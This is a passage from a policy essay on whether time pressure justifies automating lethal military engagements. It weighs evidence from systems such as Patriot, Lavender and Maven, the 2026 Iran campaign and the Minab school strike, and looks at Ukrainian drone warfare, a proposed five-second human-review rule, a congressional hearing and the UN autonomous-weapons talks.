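3. A machine can, with an acceptable rate of error.
4. The force has no other way to gain time.
5. Therefore the force should automate the engagement.

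All four premises are plausible when someone fires a grenade at a tank from close range. The crew can't respond before the grenade arrives, a system such as Trophy can, and there is no time to move the tank. The danger to nearby soldiers may be acceptable if the grenade would otherwise kill the crew.

The argument from time pressure assumes that an automatic shot does less harm than no shot, but whether that is true depends on what the force is defending. Its conclusion is also too broad, because a short deadline justifies automating only enough steps to meet it, and only against threats that impose that deadline. A ship that needs automatic fire against a fast missile may not need it against a slow drone.

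### Where the premises fail

A force can measure whether people are too slow, but it may rely on assumed times instead, as Jones and colleagues did. If a crew has 15 seconds to act and takes 12 in realistic exercises, time pressure doesn't justify automation, even if a machine would be faster.

Most of the difficulty with errors is in deciding which are acceptable. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there are few objects to confuse. He rejects them for close combat on the ground, where a person at a window may be hanging laundry or preparing to fire.

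The mistake in Ramos's title is one he made in 2009, while leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan. After twenty hours of fighting, his snipers, his machine-gun team and radio intercepts all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He authorised his men to fire, they fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that flagged contradictions between sensors might have helped, but that a machine should not make the decision to fire. The incident is better evidence for such software than for human judgement.

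Newer software also makes errors harder to predict. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that Aegis and Patriot follow rules written by engineers, whereas machine-learning systems derive theirs from training data and can give wrong answers with high confidence in unfamiliar places. Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for analysing intelligence and finding targets, at first had representative images only from the region around Afghanistan. It was of little use in Ukraine in 2022 until its developers added satellite images of that country. The older systems' record is therefore weak evidence of how newer ones will perform.

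Automation may be the only way for a captain under attack to gain time, even if the government had other options. A defence ministry chooses between sensors and automatic weapons years before an attack, and it can buy a radar aircraft to give the captain more warning. Automation may still be cheaper, but then the justification for it is cost rather than time pressure.

### Imposed deadlines and chosen tempo

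To find out whether a deadline is real, a commander can ask what would happen if the force waited.

| Target | Who sets the deadline | If the force waits an hour |
|---|---|---|
| A missile flying at a ship | The attacker | The missile hits |
| A mobile launcher | Its crew, who may leave at any time | The launcher may fire or escape |
| An office building on a prepared list | The force's own plan | Usually little, unless people or equipment leave |

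A force that attacks buildings quickly has mostly chosen its own pace. It may have good reasons, since fast strikes can destroy missiles before the enemy fires them, and a slower campaign may also lead to deaths. But the commander is weighing the harm from delay against the harm from mistakes, and can't claim that checking targets is impossible.

If 1 per cent of 1,000 listed targets are wrong and a ten-minute check of each would catch half of the errors, checking them all would prevent five mistaken strikes. It would take 167 hours of work, about one shift for 21 people. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the choice as "how fast you choose to — or can afford not to — run with scissors" (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, CNN, 2026).

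A fast pace also leaves less time for questions that the law doesn't settle. In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) writes that British targeting involves a legal adviser, who considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser, who considers whether it is wise. A lawful strike may still divide a coalition or anger a country whose support a peace settlement needs. Summers doubts that existing oversight can keep up with AI-assisted targeting and wants allied governments to redesign it, starting by agreeing on which judgements should remain human.

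### Target selection in Gaza and Iran

The reports about Lavender, the Israeli system mentioned earlier, describe a pace chosen to meet the demand for strikes, with no suggestion that every target was about to escape. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security website, summarising the original reporting by +972 Magazine and Local Call, junior operators were under extreme pressure to strike quickly and could not properly check the system's lists at that pace.

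The report of 20-second reviews comes from one unnamed Lavender user's recollection, so it doesn't establish an average. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Even if both statements are accurate, they don't show how long people spent on each name.

American officials have published more about speed, but not about review. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told a House subcommittee that Maven and a data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. He wrote that these systems had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and that the time to synchronise targeting across the region had fallen from weeks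 to hours.

The two claims are probably about different things. A whole engagement can't take only seconds, since a cruise missile's flight alone may last 20 minutes. The figure in seconds most likely describes how long the software takes to process data or prepare a proposal.

In a sworn declaration, Stanley gave a figure of 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours, as Schogol (2026) reported in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. That averages one target every 2.9 minutes, but reviewers may have had longer for each. Fifty teams working in parallel could have spent almost two and a half hours on each target, and five teams about 14 minutes. Staff may also have checked many of the targets before the war. Outsiders cannot calculate the review time per target without knowing the number of reviewers and their working hours.

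Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". Sources familiar with the operations told CNN that AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude, had sifted data and flagged potential targets. Both statements can be true if people approved what the software proposed. Small Wars Journal (2026) cites a report in The New Yorker that a Maven user needed four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it. The number of clicks does not measure how much time the user spent between them.

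On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Military Times, 2026). US military investigators said American forces had probably carried out the strike. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether AI had identified the school as a target. By mid-September, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

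The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Satellite images show that a wall went up between them sometime from 2013 to 2016. The school also had a website. The United States and Israel chose when to start the war, so no Iranian deadline prevented anyone from checking the building beforehand.

A Guardian writer quoted by Small Wars Journal blames both the people who failed to update a database and those who built a system "fast enough to make that failure lethal". That may be right, but an outdated database can also cause a mistaken strike in a slow, manual chain. Speed makes the error more dangerous mainly by letting a force act on more outdated entries before anyone notices that one is wrong.

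### The case for speed

Slowing down can also lose a battle. The Cipher Brief's article argues that as long as a person makes the decision, faster software can speed up only the other steps. An opponent that removes human approval could then act first. Ross Coffman, a retired American general, told Schogol that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to do this, though Schogol's article gives no other evidence.

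The advantage of acting first depends on how long the weapons take to arrive. Suppose two ships detect each other at the same moment, but one takes two seconds to decide and the other takes 30. If their missiles fly for five minutes, the slower ship can still fire long before anything hits it. But if two robot vehicles meet at 500 m and their shells arrive in under a second, the faster one wins before the slower one has decided. Removing human approval therefore brings the largest advantage at close range on the ground, where Ramos thinks machines are least able to tell targets from civilians.

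The article also argues that approval may already be a formality. Reviewers who repeat the machine's work lose much of the time it saved, but those who don't can catch only obvious errors. A reviewer who catches nothing slows the force down without making it safer. The article compares this with a Microsoft programme in which engineers in China maintained US government cloud systems. American "digital escorts" entered the changes for them, often without understanding what they were entering.

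The article recommends either making the review genuine, by slowing the system or narrowing its task, or admitting that the decision is automatic and designing controls for that. Reviewers could also use different evidence, by comparing every target with a current list of schools and hospitals. This takes far less work than repeating the whole analysis, and it could catch an error that the software and its database share.

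### When both sides speed up

An advantage in speed lasts only until the opponent matches it. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. If only one side removes human approval, it gains 3 units and the slower side loses 3. Any side that removes approval also loses 2 units through mistakes. Each cell gives the result for "our" side.

| | Opponent keeps approval | Opponent removes approval |
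|---|---|---|
| We keep approval | 0 | −3 |
| We remove approval | +1 | −2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by removing approval, whatever the other does. Both therefore remove it and end up at −2, although both would have been at 0 if they had kept it.

The dilemma disappears if the harm from mistakes outweighs the advantage. If that harm is 4 units, our side does better by keeping human approval in both columns. A force that underestimates its own error rate may therefore join a race it would do better to avoid. An agreement to keep human approval could help, but the two sides would struggle to verify it, because a weapon that waits for a person can look identical to one that doesn't.

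Machines that respond to each other can also start an unintended fight. Suppose two rival fleets each have a system that wrongly detects an attack once in ten years and fires back at the other fleet. Without officers to check the alarms, one of the fleets would fire by mistake about once every five years. If officers caught nine out of ten false alarms, this would happen about once every 50 years. The other fleet's system would then fire back as designed, because the missiles it detects are real. An automatic gun that only shoots down incoming missiles carries less of this risk, since shells fired at a false echo usually fall into the sea.

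In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to think and correctly judged it a false alarm. He doubted the report mainly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles, an expectation the sensors could not measure.

Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, warns that automated systems could cause accidental conflict, and that a partly invented intelligence assessment could be approved in seconds. She cites a US Navy test in which operators lost control of a drone for three minutes and it capsized a tugboat. The accident shows how quickly people can lose control, but the test involved no opponent who might have shot back.

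### Ukraine's other reasons for automating

In Ukraine, a shortage of time is only one of several reasons for automation. A Cipher Brief article on the Ukrainian experience describes brigades under attack from Rubicon, a Russian drone unit. One brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week. Front-line units have 50 to 60 per cent of the personnel they should have, and some have only 30 per cent. Evacuating a wounded soldier takes one to three days. Jamming cuts the links between drones and their operators.

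These problems call for different kinds of automation, and most of them don't require a machine to choose the target.

| Problem | What automation can do | Can a person still approve the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Fly the last part of the route without a signal | Yes, before the link fails |
| Too few people | Sort images and fly several drones per operator | Yes, if the queue stays short |
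| Danger to operators | Move them farther away | Yes, as long as the link works |
| Large drone raids | Intercept without approval for each shot | Sometimes not in time |

An operator who approves a strike before the link fails can't call it off afterwards. If the drone flies the last 600 m by itself at 30 m/s, that leaves 20 seconds in which a civilian car may pull up beside the target. But the operator has still chosen the target, whereas a drone that searches by itself would choose its own.

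Ukraine has also reduced the danger to soldiers without giving up human control. In late 2025, armed ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days, according to The Cipher Brief. Operators controlled them from safe places, and crews reloaded them every 48 hours.

Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform, identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera feeds, or more than one a minute, and people validate them. At five minutes each, the checks would take 1,000 hours a week, which is the work of 25 people at 40 hours each. An army short of soldiers may not have 25 analysts to spare, but that is a staffing problem, which it could also ease by checking only the assets it intends to attack.

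The Octopus interceptor comes closest to fitting the argument that speed justifies automation. It is designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. The article argues that waiting for approval during a mass raid can lead to more deaths than it prevents, but gives no casualty figures for either arrangement. The claim is plausible in Ukraine because the government has closed its airspace to civil aircraft, so an interceptor has fewer harmless objects to hit. A country with open airports would also have to weigh the risk to airliners.

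### A guaranteed five seconds

ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could extend this minimum. They could also waive it when a mission required, but would then have to notify Congress. The rule would cover attacks on people, ships, vehicles and aircraft where there is time to wait, but not time-critical defences. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a shorter version of the proposal, lists active protection systems, C-RAM and other interceptors of incoming munitions as exceptions.

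The number comes mainly from research on drivers who take over from automated cars. Drivers with less than about three seconds could not form even a minimal understanding of the traffic. Their understanding improved with more time, up to about seven seconds, and then levelled off. ARI also cites research in which position updates delayed by about ten seconds made it harder for soldiers to tell friend from foe, and it treats ten seconds as an upper limit.

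Neither result transfers well. The driving result is about seeing where other cars are, but an officer has to judge whether a contact is hostile, which may depend on evidence that is not on the screen. The ten-second result concerns old data, but a display can keep updating while an officer thinks, so the result does not show that a longer review would do harm.

ARI's third piece of evidence is the Patriot that shot down a British Tornado in 2003. ARI says the operator had less than ten seconds, while the British board of inquiry put the time at about a minute. If the board is right, the crew had far more than five seconds and still fired. ARI acknowledges that five seconds might not have prevented the incident, and that time is useless without training, good displays and commanders who encourage doubt. It also recommends that developers certify, before they win a contract, what data trained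 a system and where it is likely to fail.

Given the response times assumed earlier for an air defence officer, most vetoes would take longer than five seconds, so a five-second minimum delay would offer little protection if the weapon fired when the time ran out. ARI wants weapons to normally wait for a person's decision, but a law would have to require this explicitly, because a minimum delay alone doesn't guarantee it.

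The five-second minimum would have changed little in the cases that prompted the debate. A 20-second Lavender review is already four times that long. Reviewing 2,000 targets in Iran for five seconds each would take less than three hours, spread over four days. An officer could also comply by looking at a list of 50 targets for five seconds, unless the law required five seconds for each target.

Another problem with the exceptions is that a machine may decide whether they apply. Interceptions of incoming missiles would be exempt, but attacks on aircraft would not. The Patriot had labelled the Tornado as a missile, so the same error would have exempted the attack from the safeguard meant to prevent such errors. Congress could reduce this danger by limiting the exception to weapons and places where crewed aircraft are unlikely to meet the criteria.

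The main objection to the proposal is that an opponent without such a rule would be faster. ARI replies that American systems already operate with delays, and that the exceptions cover cases where seconds matter. In its example, a naval officer has to approve a strike on a fast attack boat immediately. But at 40 knots the boat would cover about 100 m in five seconds, so unless it was about to fire, the officer could take much longer than the proposed minimum.

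### The hearing in Washington

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. Military Times reported that several witnesses doubted whether a final human approval is enough. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, said AI was shortening decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said. She wanted tests under realistic time pressure, including tests of whether operators can interrupt a system.

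Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought the debate focused too much on how autonomous a system is. He thought it mattered just as much whether the system relies on statistical inference, how it fails and whether anyone can reconstruct its reasoning. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, cautioned against blaming AI for every problem. AI can also help verify intelligence, and people decide beforehand how much civilian harm they will accept.

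The most practical proposals were about keeping records. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA suggested that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties state whether AI played a part. Feldstein wanted the Pentagon to check after strikes whether its systems had identified the right targets. Such data would provide the error rates on which the argument from speed depends. But in May the Pentagon's inspector general had found that the department's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and the funding for its data platform, and that its senior committee had stopped meeting.

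The hearing opened with an account of an incident in Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. Two young men were firing a machine gun from a car. Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader, made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. The story only weakly supports a minimum review time, because Ellison probably had only a moment to decide. It better supports giving whoever decides a direct view of the target, which an officer looking at a label on a screen lacks.

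### The international talks

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In early September 2026, its expert group agreed on a non-binding text. The text affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But the final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes.

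Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons hoped that the review conference in Geneva, which began on 16 November, would start negotiations. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), by Human Rights Watch and two other organisations, had called for a treaty within a year. The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker decision that states will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The final wording mentions neither negotiations nor prohibitions. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused the word "negotiate" in the last hours.

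The expert group has two years to write the instrument and will also recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity, citing an October UN resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations.

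Accounts differ on who opposes a treaty. Løvold, who supports one, blames both Russia and the United States. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report, cites diplomats who told The Guardian that Russia deliberately obstructed the talks while the American delegates looked for a compromise. It counts European states among those open to a protocol, but also lists Britain, France and Germany as opponents of a binding law.

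News reports about the conference mention no separate rule for time-critical defence. The likely consequences have to be worked out from the general positions.

| Position | General rule | Probable result for a gun that fires automatically at missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Red Cross | Ban unpredictable weapons and those that target people; restrict the rest | Legal within limits |
| Stop Killer Robots, a campaign | Ban weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control; restrict the rest | Legal if limits set in advance count as control |
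| United States | National guidelines, with flexibility about human judgement | Legal, and exempt from senior review under Directive 3000.09 |
| Russia | Existing law is enough | Legal under the general law of war |

The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* reported in March that an earlier draft from the expert group called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". That wording could allow less control over a gun with two seconds to fire than over a drone with an hour to search. It could also let a state describe almost any deadline as context, including one it set itself.

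The talks concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. An instrument on such weapons would probably not cover software such as Maven, which proposes targets for people to approve, even if those people spent only a few seconds on each target.
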